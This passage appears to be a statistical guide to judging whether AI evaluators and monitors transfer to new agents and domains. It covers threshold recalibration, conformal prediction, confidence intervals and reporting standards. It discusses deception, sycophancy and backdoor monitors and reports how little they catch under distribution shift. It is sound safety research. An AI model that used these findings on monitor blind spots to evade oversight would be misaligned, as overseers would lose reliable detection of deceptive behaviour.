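Recalculating the threshold so that 1% of the stored harmless prompts exceed it brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine first-phase comparisons. This works because the false positive rate depends only on harmless cases, but the stored prompts must resemble those the deployed model receives. Harmless prompts also can't be used to measure how many harmful prompts the new threshold catches.

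The method is harder to use on agents. A deception monitor would need runs of the new agent that are known to be honest. A classifier that predicts success would need failed runs in place of harmless prompts, and someone must first check the runs' outcomes.

The right threshold can change with the kind of input, even if the model stays the same. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The detector works by detecting drops in a quantity called the acceptance rate. On clean inputs, this rate averaged about 0.83 for maths problems but 0.68 for news summaries. A threshold just below the normal range for maths would therefore flag many clean summaries, even though the detector separated clean from triggered summaries with an AUROC of 0.874.

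Thresholds don't always drift far. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for language model agents on 762 requests unlike those used to build them. With thresholds certified for a false positive rate of at most 5%, the actual rates were 1.8% to 3.3%. With a limit of 10%, they were 6.4% to 10.5%, and only one monitor exceeded the limit. But such strict thresholds reduce detection. At the 5% limit, the monitors caught 62% to 71% of the cases they were meant to flag, although their AUROCs were between 0.91 and 0.94.

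### How much does a probe catch at a 1% false positive rate?

A monitor that scores thousands of honest responses for every deceptive one is useful only if it raises very few false alarms. Only the ranking of the responses it scores as most suspicious then matters, but AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of deceptive and honest responses.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, report both measures for probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of three properties (deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy), they trained five probes, which differ in how they find a direction and combine the scores of separate tokens. The table gives the range across the five:

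| Property | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, new data | Caught at 1% false positives, familiar data | Caught at 1% false positives, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.95–1.00 | 0.57–0.72 | not measured | 2%–8% |
| High-stakes situation | 0.89–1.00 | 0.69–0.77 | 31%–94% | 2%–7% |
| Sycophancy | 0.93–0.98 | 0.80–0.88 | 60%–87% | 2%–20% |

A random score would catch 1% of deceptive responses at this setting, so 2% to 8% is very weak. If a deployed model produced 10,000 responses, 100 of them deceptive, the best of these probes would catch seven or eight and raise 99 false alarms.

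Probes with similar AUROCs can also differ greatly in how many cases they catch. On new sycophancy data, two probes had AUROCs of 0.879 and 0.861, but one caught 20% of sycophantic replies and the other 5%. The weaker one had caught 87% on familiar data, where its AUROC was 0.974, so a probe can lose almost all of its ability to catch cases while its AUROC falls only modestly.

These detection rates are probably optimistic, because Bajwa and Poesio appear to have set the 1% threshold separately on each test set. They give no figure for sets with fewer than 100 negatives, where a single false positive would push the rate above 1%. A deployed monitor would have to use a threshold set on older data, and might not achieve a 1% false positive rate.

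The deception result also depends heavily on the test data. About 93% of the new examples are role-play scenarios, on which the five probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.71. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on the remaining 54 examples, where, as in the training pairs, an identical answer is honest or deceptive depending on the system prompt.

Bajwa and Poesio chose AUROC as their main measure because, they argue, monitoring depends on ranking, and no single threshold is comparable between familiar and new data. AUROC is a reasonable way to compare probes, but a reviewer who works down a ranked list reads only the first few cases, so the share of real deception among those cases matters most.

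### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold with a formal guarantee. It replaces a single verdict with a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a success classifier, it works like this:

1. Take n labelled runs that the classifier wasn't trained on. For each, calculate 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true outcome.
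2. Sort these numbers and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. Call it q. With 99 runs, q is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new run, include each outcome whose predicted probability is at least 1 − q.

Suppose q is 0.7, so an outcome needs a probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set. A run with an 85% predicted chance of success gets the set {success}. A run with a 60% chance gets both outcomes, which amounts to abstaining.

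The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new run is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely, then its number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true outcome. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which returns both outcomes more often.

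The hit rate is the share of sets that contain the true outcome. Papers on conformal prediction call this coverage, but it isn't the share of cases decided. A set with both outcomes is always a hit, so if no set is empty, the hit rate is ca + 1 − c, the upper bound derived earlier for undecided cases. A guaranteed hit rate of 90% therefore doesn't by itself make an evaluator's verdicts 90% accurate. For example, an evaluator that decides 40% of runs and gets 75% of those right has a hit rate of 0.30 + 0.60 = 90%.

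A new agent's runs usually aren't exchangeable with old agents' runs, so the hit rate can fall far below its target. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated agents on one dataset of network traffic and tested them on another, with a target hit rate of 90%. Two of the language models still classified 77% to 78% of cases correctly, but their hit rate was zero. They had been very confident on the original data, which made q tiny, and on the new data they weren't confident enough in any answer for it to enter the set.

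In each of the study's 12 tests, at least 96% of the sets were empty. Empty sets should be rare if the cases are exchangeable, so a developer could have noticed the problem without any labels. A milder shift might be less obvious.

Much smaller changes can also matter. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) calibrated eight language models under one combination of numerical precision and sampling temperature and deployed them under another. On one set of questions, the average hit rate fell from 0.902 with matching settings to 0.639 with mismatched ones, and to 0.508 in the worst mismatch. On CommonsenseQA, the corresponding averages were 0.912, 0.827 and 0.789. More cautious methods restored the target hit rate in nearly every case but returned larger sets, which for a success classifier would mean abstaining more often.

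Weighted conformal prediction tries to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new agent's. The weight of a run x is

w(x) = (probability of x for the new agent) / (probability of x in the calibration data).

The 90% guarantee holds again if only the mix of runs has changed and the weights are exact. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates such weights from numerical representations of the prompts. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it reports consistently better hit rates than the standard method when the subject changes.

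Weighting can't supply evidence about runs that have no counterpart in the calibration data. If the new run's weight exceeds 10% of the total, including its own, the method must return both outcomes. With 99 calibration runs of weight 1, this happens once the new run's weight is above 11. An agent with a very unusual scaffold would therefore get few verdicts, which is safe but not very useful.

Weighting also fails if the same input now leads to different scores or outcomes. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated a language model on questions it answered alone, then showed it other agents' answers. When those agents all gave the same wrong answer, the hit rate fell from 90% to 74%. The questions were identical, so weighting by question could not correct the drop.

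Another approach is to bound how much the guarantee can weaken. *C-GRPO* (2026) does this using the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. If the calibration and target distributions are 0.2 apart, a 90% guarantee falls to 70% at worst. In its experiment, thresholds calibrated on school maths problems performed well above this kind of bound even on graduate-level science questions. But a team needs to know the distance to use the bound, and it can't establish that distance from unlabelled runs alone.

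Related methods can control false alarms and missed failures together. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, using a probe that predicts when a robot is about to fail. The robots were controlled by a model that reads camera images and written instructions. In every run where they could certify a threshold, both error rates met their targets under the calibration conditions. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of those runs, though this was still much better than the 0% to 21% for competing methods.

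The most reliable fix is to recalibrate on labelled runs from the new agent or domain. A 90% guarantee requires at least 9 labelled runs, because with fewer the method always returns both outcomes. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19. Limiting false positives to 1% requires at least 99 negative cases, such as responses known to be honest. These must come from the same source as the cases the monitor will judge.

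## How uncertain is a transfer result?

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Researchers could repeat a transfer study in several ways, so the right interval depends on what they would sample anew each time (the sampling unit).

| What would be new next time | Sampling unit |
|---|---|
| Runs of the same agents on the same tasks | The run |
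| Tasks from the same domain | The task, with all its runs |
| Agents | The agent configuration, with all its runs |
| Domains | The domain, with everything in it |

The choice can matter more than the number of runs. Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialBench*, tested agents on 146 problems in the analysis of biological tissue data, which came from five measurement platforms. Each agent attempted each problem three times. These are tests of agents rather than evaluators, but the statistics are the same. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 38.4% of the problems on average, and the same results support three very different intervals:

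| What would be new next time | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Runs on the same 146 problems | 36% to 41% |
| Problems from the same five platforms | 31% to 45% |
| One more platform | 19% to 61% |

The middle interval is the published one, and the other two are calculated from the published results. The last row treats the five platforms as a random sample. Accuracy ranged from 27.9% to 45.6% across them, so a sixth platform could plausibly be much easier or harder.

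### Intervals for precision and accuracy

For a proportion p̂ based on n independent cases, the simplest 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The formula works well when n is large and p̂ isn't close to 0 or 1. At the strictest threshold in Shi and colleagues' test on unseen scaffolds, the failure predictor issued about 14 verdicts, all of them right. With p̂ = 1, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which can't be correct for so few verdicts.

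The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For 14 correct verdicts out of 14, it runs from 78% to 100%.

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of true accuracies p that are compatible with the data. Its lower limit is the p at which a result at least this good would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the p at which a result this good or worse would occur 2.5% of the time. When all n verdicts are right, the lower limit solves pⁿ = 0.025. For n = 14 this gives p = 0.77, so the interval runs from 77% to 100%.

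| Correct verdicts, with no errors | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 14 | 77% to 100% |
| 30 | 88% to 100% |
| 100 | 96% to 100% |

The true precision could therefore be well below the 91.8% that the same predictor achieved at a looser threshold, even though the observed precision was 100%. Even the exact interval is too narrow if several of the 14 runs share an agent or a task, because it assumes the runs are independent.

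### Intervals for AUROC

AUROC compares pairs of cases, and each case appears in many pairs, so the number of pairs isn't a sample size. DeLong's method accounts for this. For each positive case, calculate the share of negatives that it outranks. For each negative case, calculate the share of positives that outrank it. Ties count half in both. If S₁² is the variance of the first set of numbers, S₀² the variance of the second, and there are m positives and n negatives, then

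standard error = √(S₁²/m + S₀²/n).

In the earlier example, two successes scored 0.9 and 0.4, and three failures scored 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The first success outranks all three failures and the second outranks two of them. The first failure ranks below one of the two successes, and the other failures rank below both. AUROC is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.24, so the 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 1.30. Five cases are too few, and the upper limit is impossible because AUROC cannot exceed 1. A conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) warns against symmetric error bars that extend outside the possible range.

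The bootstrap can't produce AUROC values below 0 or above 1. A program draws m positives and n negatives at random from the data, with replacement, so some cases can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates AUROC on this sample, repeats both steps 10,000 times, and reports the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Neither method gives a usable interval when AUROC is exactly 1.000. Every positive outranks every negative, so both variances in DeLong's formula are zero and every bootstrap sample gives 1.000. A cautious alternative is to match each positive with a different negative and treat each pair as one trial. With 12 lies and 12 honest answers, the lie scores higher in all 12 pairs, and the exact binomial method gives an interval from 0.74 to 1.

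Nyoma's perfect scores came from tests of roughly this size, since each subject had 12 facts. The six results also reuse the same three sets of facts, so they aren't six independent confirmations.

### When cases share a task

Fifty runs of one agent on one task contain less information than single runs on 50 tasks. If the evaluator misreads something about the task, it may get most of those 50 runs wrong. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in correctness that lies between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. When every task has m runs, the variance of the average is larger than for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

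design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

On the customer-service benchmark, Gill and colleagues tested Precog-RM on 28 tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2, with 50 runs per task. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect for accuracy would be 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and the 1,400 runs would be equivalent to about 89 independent runs. Doubling the number of runs per task would raise that figure only to 91, while doubling the number of tasks would raise it to 178.

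The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but it is realistic for language-model benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for related questions. We can work backwards from his results to an approximate ρ:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
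| MGSM (maths questions in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

The figures for DROP and RACE-H are rough because the number of questions varies from passage to passage. An evaluator's mistakes might also cluster more or less strongly than a language model's wrong answers.

A researcher with the raw results doesn't have to assume a value for ρ. Apart from a negligible correction, Miller's clustered standard error is

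(1/n) · √( Σ over clusters of [ Σ over cases in the cluster of (s − s̄) ]² ),

where s is the score of one case, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of cases. If the deviations within a cluster mostly have the same sign, they add up and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

The cluster bootstrap serves the same purpose for AUROC and other measures that aren't simple averages. It draws 28 tasks with replacement from the original 28, keeps all 50 runs of each task drawn, and recalculates the result. For a claim about new agents, it should draw whole agents instead of tasks.

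When clusters are large, even a small ρ can widen the interval considerably. In Shi and colleagues' test on unseen scaffolds, 69.0% of success verdicts were right at a threshold of 0.85. If the roughly 420 success verdicts were independent, the interval would be 64% to 73%. But they came from six scaffolds, with about 70 verdicts each. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 7.9 and the interval widens to 56% to 80%. Six clusters are also too few for this calculation to be reliable, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

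Runs can be clustered by both issue and agent. Each of Shi and colleagues' runs on SWE-bench Verified shares its issue with up to 15 others and its agent with nearly 500. The uncertainty estimate for a claim about new agents on new issues has to account for both kinds of clustering, for example by resampling agents and issues separately in each bootstrap round.

### Two ways to handle repeated runs

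Workman and colleagues average the three runs of each problem, then calculate a t-interval from the 146 averages. Miller also recommends this method for repeated answers. For Claude Opus 4.5, the method gives a margin of 7.1 percentage points. Treating all 438 runs as independent would have given 4.6 points, which is too small because the three runs of a problem usually had similar outcomes (ρ is about 0.7).

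Their interval still treats the 146 problems as independent, although many share a dataset. For example, all 43 problems from one platform concern ovary tissue. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow even for new problems, if those come from new datasets.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, resamples individual trials instead. The tasks are customer-service requests in which the agent must follow an airline's written policy. Seven of the 50 tasks depend on an ambiguous rule, and each model attempted each task four times. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of trials on the seven ambiguous tasks and 64.5% on the other 43. Cao bootstraps an interval for the gap by drawing from the 28 trials on ambiguous tasks as if they were independent, and doing the same for the other 172.

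Four trials of one task are not independent, though. GPT-5 failed all four trials on three of the seven tasks and passed all four on another. The printed results allow three estimates of the standard error of the 32.1%:

| Assumption | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The seven tasks are fixed and only the trials would be new | 6.8 points |
| All 28 trials are independent, as in Cao's bootstrap | 8.8 points |
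| The tasks would be new | 14.1 points |

Cao's method overstates the uncertainty about these seven tasks and understates the uncertainty about ambiguous tasks in general. With 28 independent trials, the interval for GPT-5's success rate would be roughly 15% to 49%, well below the 64.5% on the other tasks. A t-interval across the seven tasks runs from 0% to 67%, which includes 64.5%.

Cao's broader argument has support beyond this gap. For example, the benchmark's maintainers revised all seven tasks in a later version, which suggests that they also found problems. But the claim that ambiguity lowers GPT-5's score is much less certain than 28 trials would suggest.

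### What can three held-out models tell us?

When Precog-RM was trained on runs from two of three models and tested on runs from the third, its AUROC was 0.837 on GPT-5-mini, 0.868 on Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and 0.801 on DeepSeek-V3.2. For a claim about new models, the sample size is three, even though these numbers come from thousands of runs.

The mean is 0.835 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.034. With k models, the 95% confidence interval for the average over all such models is

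mean ± t · s/√k,

where t depends on the number of models. For three models it is 4.30, instead of the 1.96 used for large samples, because three values give a very poor estimate of s. The interval runs from 0.75 to 0.92.

A team that is about to use the evaluator on one new model needs a prediction interval, which also allows for how much models differ from one another:

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k).

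This gives a range from 0.67 to 1, so Precog-RM could be anything from a weak evaluator to a perfect one.

These intervals also depend on several doubtful assumptions:

- The three results share training data. DeepSeek's runs, for example, helped to train the evaluators tested on both of the other models.
- The models aren't a random sample. Gill and colleagues chose them to differ in ability, and the next model a team uses will probably be newer than all three.
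- The formula assumes that AUROCs follow a normal distribution, although AUROC can't exceed 1. Repeating the calculation on the log-odds scale, which respects that limit, gives a prediction interval of 0.60 to 0.95. Three values can't show which version is better.

If the new model is exchangeable with the old ones, the ranking argument behind conformal prediction applies whatever the shape of the distribution. The new model then has a 25% chance of scoring below 0.801, the lowest of the three results, and only a 50% chance of scoring between the lowest and the highest. A researcher would need results from 39 models for their range to have a 95% chance of containing the next result.

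The cluster bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of few clusters. When it resamples three models with replacement, it picks the lowest-scoring model all three times in 1 in 27 resamples, or 3.7%. That is more than 2.5%, so the lower limit is the lowest result. The upper limit is the highest result for the same reason. The bootstrap interval therefore runs from 0.801 to 0.868, less than half the width of the t-interval.

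### Standard deviations over seeds and folds

Papers often report a result as a mean ± a standard deviation across random seeds or folds. This range is not a confidence interval, though readers may take it for one.

A standard deviation describes how much individual results vary, and collecting more results doesn't make it smaller. The standard error of the mean of k results is the standard deviation divided by √k, and a 95% interval extends on either side of the mean by the standard error times the appropriate t value. With three seeds, "± one standard deviation" covers the true mean only about 77% of the time, and the 95% interval is 2.5 times as wide.

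More seriously, changing the seed may not change the factor the result is meant to generalise over, such as the tasks. With about 33 labelled runs per task, Precog-RM scored an AUROC of 0.950 ± 0.009 on DeepSeek's customer-service runs. The 0.009 is the standard deviation across three folds, which contain different runs of the same 28 tasks, so it doesn't measure how much the score would vary with new tasks. If the AUROCs of individual tasks had a standard deviation of 0.08 (an assumed value), the 95% margin on the mean AUROC for new tasks would be ±0.03.

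Overlapping standard deviations also don't show that two results are equal. When Gill and colleagues used Precog-RM to stop training runs early, they reported that four of six settings ended within one standard deviation of ordinary training. In one of these four, which cut computation by 47%, a 95% interval for the change in the agent's success rate runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 5, so the result is compatible with either no loss or a large one.

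For the setting that cut computation by 63%, the interval runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 1. A real loss is more likely than the interval alone suggests, because performance fell in all three comparisons where Gill and colleagues loosened the threshold and changed nothing else.

According to the checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, authors should name the source of variation behind each error bar and say whether the bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. Both are easy to add to a table's caption.

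### Why cross-validation makes intervals too narrow

The folds of a leave-one-agent-out test share most of their training data, so their errors are correlated, and a confidence interval calculated as if they were independent will usually be too narrow.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, analysed how these relations affect the variance of the average error. With n cases in folds of m cases each, the variance is

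(1/n)σ² + ((m − 1)/n)ω + ((n − m)/n)γ.

Here σ² is the variance of a single error. ω is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, which arises because the same trained model produced both. γ is the covariance of two errors in different folds, which arises because the folds' training sets overlap and each fold is part of the other's training data. The usual standard error includes only the first term.

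Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no formula can estimate the variance of a k-fold cross-validation result without bias for every possible distribution of data. Any such formula must combine products of errors, and the expected value of each product includes the square of the average error. For that square to cancel, the weights on the three kinds of product must add up to 0. But to match the true variance, the weights must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1, where n is the number of examples and m is the number in each fold. Repeating cross-validation with new random splits doesn't help, because every split reuses the same data.

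In simulations with linear regression, Bengio and Grandvalet found that ignoring the two covariances could cause an error about as large as the variance itself. This error was largest when samples were small or outliers made the trained model unstable.

Later work has found partial solutions. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) simulated a classifier with 90 cases and 1,000 features, of which only four mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. A probe trained on a few dozen examples with thousands of coordinates also has far more features than examples, so its intervals may be too narrow as well.

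Their solution is nested cross-validation. It sets one fold aside, runs ordinary cross-validation on the rest, and compares the resulting estimate with the error on the fold it set aside. Repeating this for every fold shows how far such estimates tend to be from the true error. In their experiments, confidence intervals built this way were consistently closer to their intended coverage than those from ordinary cross-validation. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) adapts the method to the C-index, a ranking measure related to AUROC.

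The main drawback of nested cross-validation is the extra training, as *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) points out. If each of Shi and colleagues' 16 agents were a fold, nesting would require another 120 evaluators, one for each pair of agents left out together. That is feasible for decision trees but would take a lot of compute for fine-tuned judges. With Gill and colleagues' three models, each inner evaluator would have only one model to learn from. The theory also assumes independent cases, so using whole agents as folds would need its own validation.

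Bates and colleagues describe other results in which simpler standard errors are valid for large samples, including one for AUROC. Several of these results require the learning method to be stable, meaning that a small change in the training data barely changes the evaluator. Removing one agent might count as a small change when there are 37 agents, but not when there are three.

Bates and colleagues also proved that, for linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many similar datasets better than it estimates the error of the particular model in hand, which is what a developer wants to know. A good leave-one-agent-out result is thus evidence about a way of building evaluators, and the one evaluator that a team deploys may be better or worse than that result suggests.

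### Comparing two evaluators, or many

When two evaluators judge the same cases, hard cases tend to lower both scores. Comparing their separate intervals ignores this. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each case and then the standard error of those differences, which is equivalent to

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r),

where r is the correlation between the two evaluators' scores. If both standard errors are 3 points and r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 3.0 points, instead of 4.2 for evaluators tested on separate cases. Related cases need a clustered version of the formula.

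A paired comparison can support a conclusion even with only three models. Precog-RM trained on two other models had a higher AUROC than the average for versions trained on one other model, by 0.029 on DeepSeek, 0.051 on Qwen3 and 0.043 on GPT-5-mini. The mean gain is 0.041, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.07, which is narrower than the 0.17-wide interval for the two-model score itself. The caveats about shared training data and the choice of models still apply.

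The gain over the better of the two single-model versions is less certain, with a mean of 0.028 and an interval from −0.02 to 0.07. This comparison is slightly unfair to the two-model versions, because the better single model is selected by its test score on the target.

Testing many domains also makes false positives more likely. Kumar's study of deception probes contains 24 cross-domain scores. If 24 useless probes each had a 5% chance of looking significantly different from chance, and the tests were independent, at least one would do so 71% of the time. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 24 would need a p-value below 0.002. It remains valid when the tests share data, though it is then stricter than necessary.

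Intervals need the same adjustment if readers will search them for the best or worst case. Gill and colleagues' three models and three benchmarks make nine combinations. If each had an independent 95% interval, all nine intervals would contain their true values only 63% of the time. Making each interval about 40% wider would raise this to at least 95%.

### When there are only two or three domains

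The version of Precog-RM trained on customer service had an AUROC of 0.745 on function calling and 0.619 on clinical diagnosis. With only two values, the critical t value is 12.7, and the 95% interval for the mean AUROC over all unseen domains runs from −0.12 to 1.48. This interval includes every possible AUROC, so the two results don't usefully narrow the estimate of that mean.

More domains help quickly at first. The table shows the 95% margins around the mean if the standard deviation between domains is 0.10:

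| Domains tested | Margin for the average domain | Margin for one new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±0.90 | ±1.56 |
| 3 | ±0.25 | ±0.50 |
| 5 | ±0.12 | ±0.30 |
| 10 | ±0.07 | ±0.24 |
| 20 | ±0.05 | ±0.21 |

Testing more domains shrinks the margin for the average domain, but the margin for one new domain never falls below about 0.20, because the domains themselves differ. A researcher who tests 20 domains can know the average well and still not predict the next result closely.

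When there are only two or three domains, researchers should report every value and give no interval for unseen domains. Each value can still have an interval, labelled as covering new tasks within that domain. For Precog-RM, that would mean reporting 0.745 and 0.619 separately, each with an interval computed by resampling whole tasks, and leaving out their average of 0.682.

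## What does an honest transfer report look like?

The data in this example are invented. A team has trained an evaluator to predict whether a coding agent's run will succeed. Like the system built by Shi and colleagues, it gives a verdict of success or failure only when it is confident, and otherwise marks the run undecided. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses only four scores: 0.95 (success), 0.6 and 0.4 (both undecided), and 0.05 (failure). On new runs by the agents in its training data, the evaluator's AUROC was 0.91 and 5% of its verdicts were wrong.

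The team then tested it on four new agent configurations doing coding tasks, and on one familiar configuration working in three new domains. Each of these seven targets has its own tasks, with one run per task, and contains 100 successful and 100 failed runs. The table lists how many runs got each score, in the order 0.95, 0.6, 0.4, 0.05:

| Target (invented data) | Successful runs | Failed runs |
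|---|---|---|
| Configuration 1 | 60, 20, 15, 5 | 5, 15, 20, 60 |
| Configuration 2 | 55, 25, 14, 6 | 7, 18, 20, 55 |
| Configuration 3 | 50, 25, 17, 8 | 10, 20, 20, 50 |
| Configuration 4 | 40, 25, 20, 15 | 15, 25, 25, 35 |
| Web research | 46, 25, 19, 10 | 10, 20, 25, 45 |
| Data analysis | 6, 62, 31, 1 | 1, 30, 62, 7 |
| Customer service | 10, 15, 25, 50 | 45, 25, 18, 12 |

### The flattering version

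The team could report all this in one sentence: "Our evaluator generalises to seven unseen agents and domains, with an AUROC of 0.84 (95% CI 0.81 to 0.87)."

The arithmetic is correct. The team noticed that the evaluator ranked customer-service runs backwards, so they reversed those scores. They then dropped the 681 undecided runs and pooled the other 719 as if they were independent. With the original scores and all 1,400 runs, the pooled AUROC is 0.70. Reversing the customer-service scores raises it to 0.78, and also dropping the undecided runs raises it to 0.84.

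### The full version

| Target (invented data) | What is new | Tasks included | Runs decided | Signed AUROC (95% interval for new tasks) | Wrong verdicts at source thresholds | Baseline AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration 1 | prompt | 200 of 204 (98%) | 65% | 0.88 (0.83–0.93) | 10 of 130 (8%) | 0.66 |
| Configuration 2 | model | 200 of 206 (97%) | 62% | 0.85 (0.80–0.90) | 13 of 123 (11%) | 0.64 |
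| Configuration 3 | model | 200 of 210 (95%) | 59% | 0.80 (0.74–0.86) | 18 of 118 (15%) | 0.65 |
| Configuration 4 | model and scaffold | 200 of 235 (85%) | 53% | 0.67 (0.60–0.74) | 30 of 105 (29%) | 0.63 |
| Web research | domain | 200 of 222 (90%) | 56% | 0.77 (0.71–0.83) | 20 of 111 (18%) | 0.61 |
| Data analysis | domain | 200 of 250 (80%) | 8% | 0.70 (0.63–0.76) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 0.71 |
| Customer service | domain | 200 of 213 (94%) | 59% | 0.22 (0.16–0.29) | 95 of 117 (81%) | 0.52 |

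The team excluded runs that crashed within five steps. The baseline ranks runs by length alone, shortest first, because shorter runs succeeded more often in the source data.

The intervals in the table cover new tasks for the same target. The mean AUROC across the four configurations is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.94 for the mean over new configurations. The 95% prediction interval for a single new configuration is 0.47 to 1. Three domains are too few to give a useful interval for new domains.

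The claim that survives is much narrower than the flattering one:

"On new coding tasks, the evaluator ranked runs well for three new configurations that used a familiar scaffold (AUROC 0.80 to 0.88). With a new scaffold, it was not clearly better than ranking by run length. Of three new domains, it beat run length only in web research, where 18% of its verdicts were wrong. It gave a verdict on only 8% of data-analysis runs, and it tended to rank failed customer-service runs above successful ones. Anyone using it on another agent or domain should label some runs first."

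The 5% error rate didn't carry over either. The rate was higher on every target, although the increase for configuration 1 could be chance, and the 15 verdicts on data analysis are too few to tell.

### The average and the worst target

The average AUROC across the three domains is 0.56. Like a pooled figure, this average hides the difference between a moderately good result on web research and a strong reversal on customer service.

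A target on which the evaluator does poorly can also account for a much larger share of the errors than of the runs. Suppose 900 of a company's next 1,000 runs resemble those of configuration 1 and the other 100 are customer-service runs. At the rates in the table, the evaluator would give about 45 wrong verdicts on the 900 coding runs and 48 on the 100 customer-service runs.

A report should lead with the average when the targets are a reasonable sample of future uses and a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. This applies to a researcher comparing two training methods across 20 benchmarks. It also applies to a company estimating how much computation it will save, if it weights each target by how often it expects to encounter that target.

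A report should lead with the result on the worst target when a single failure could do serious harm, or when users can't tell in advance which target their case resembles. Both are usually true of a deception monitor used on a new agent.

But the worst result depends on how many targets a team tested. If AUROCs vary normally around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.09, the lowest of four will average about 0.71 and the lowest of 20 about 0.63. Comparing worst results across studies would penalise the team that tested more targets. Reports should give the number of targets next to the worst result, and comparisons should use targets that both studies tested. The lowest result is also partly due to chance, so a team with budget left should retest that target on fresh tasks.

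### What medicine requires

Medical researchers face a similar problem, because a diagnostic test's accuracy can change from one hospital to another. They check the test on patients from elsewhere, which they call external validation, and they have had rules for reporting accuracy studies since 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every such study should report. It stresses that sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy people the test classifies correctly) are not fixed properties of a test.

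In the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) give a 27-item checklist for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health, including machine-learning models. They write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and prefer to say that a study evaluates a model on particular data.

The closest equivalent for AI evaluations is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published as *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It has 28 criteria. The table compares the three on the points that matter for transfer:

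| Point | STARD 2015 | TRIPOD+AI | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| How test data differ from training data | no item | required | no item |
| Excluded cases | flow diagram | flow of participants and reasons for omitting data | number of test questions used and how they were chosen |
| Undecided cases | how authors handled them | no item | no item |
| Thresholds | whether authors set them in advance | how authors chose them | whether authors set them before the test |
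| Uncertainty | interval or similar | interval | interval or similar, and number of runs |
| Differences between sites or groups | any analyses done | results, if examined | no item |
| Baseline | no item | no item | human or other comparison |
| Sampling unit of the interval | no item | no item | no item |
| Direction of the score | no item | no item | no item |

Most of the medical items still apply if we replace patients with runs and hospitals with configurations or domains. A flow diagram would start with all the runs collected and end with the runs decided. Some items, such as disease severity, have no exact equivalent, although task difficulty is close.

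TRIPOD+AI's item on differences between hospitals comes closest to requiring a separate row for each target, but authors can satisfy it without examining those differences. STARD's item on indeterminate results covers how authors handled them but doesn't explicitly require a count. A transfer report needs stricter versions of both items, requiring a row for each target and a count of indeterminate results.

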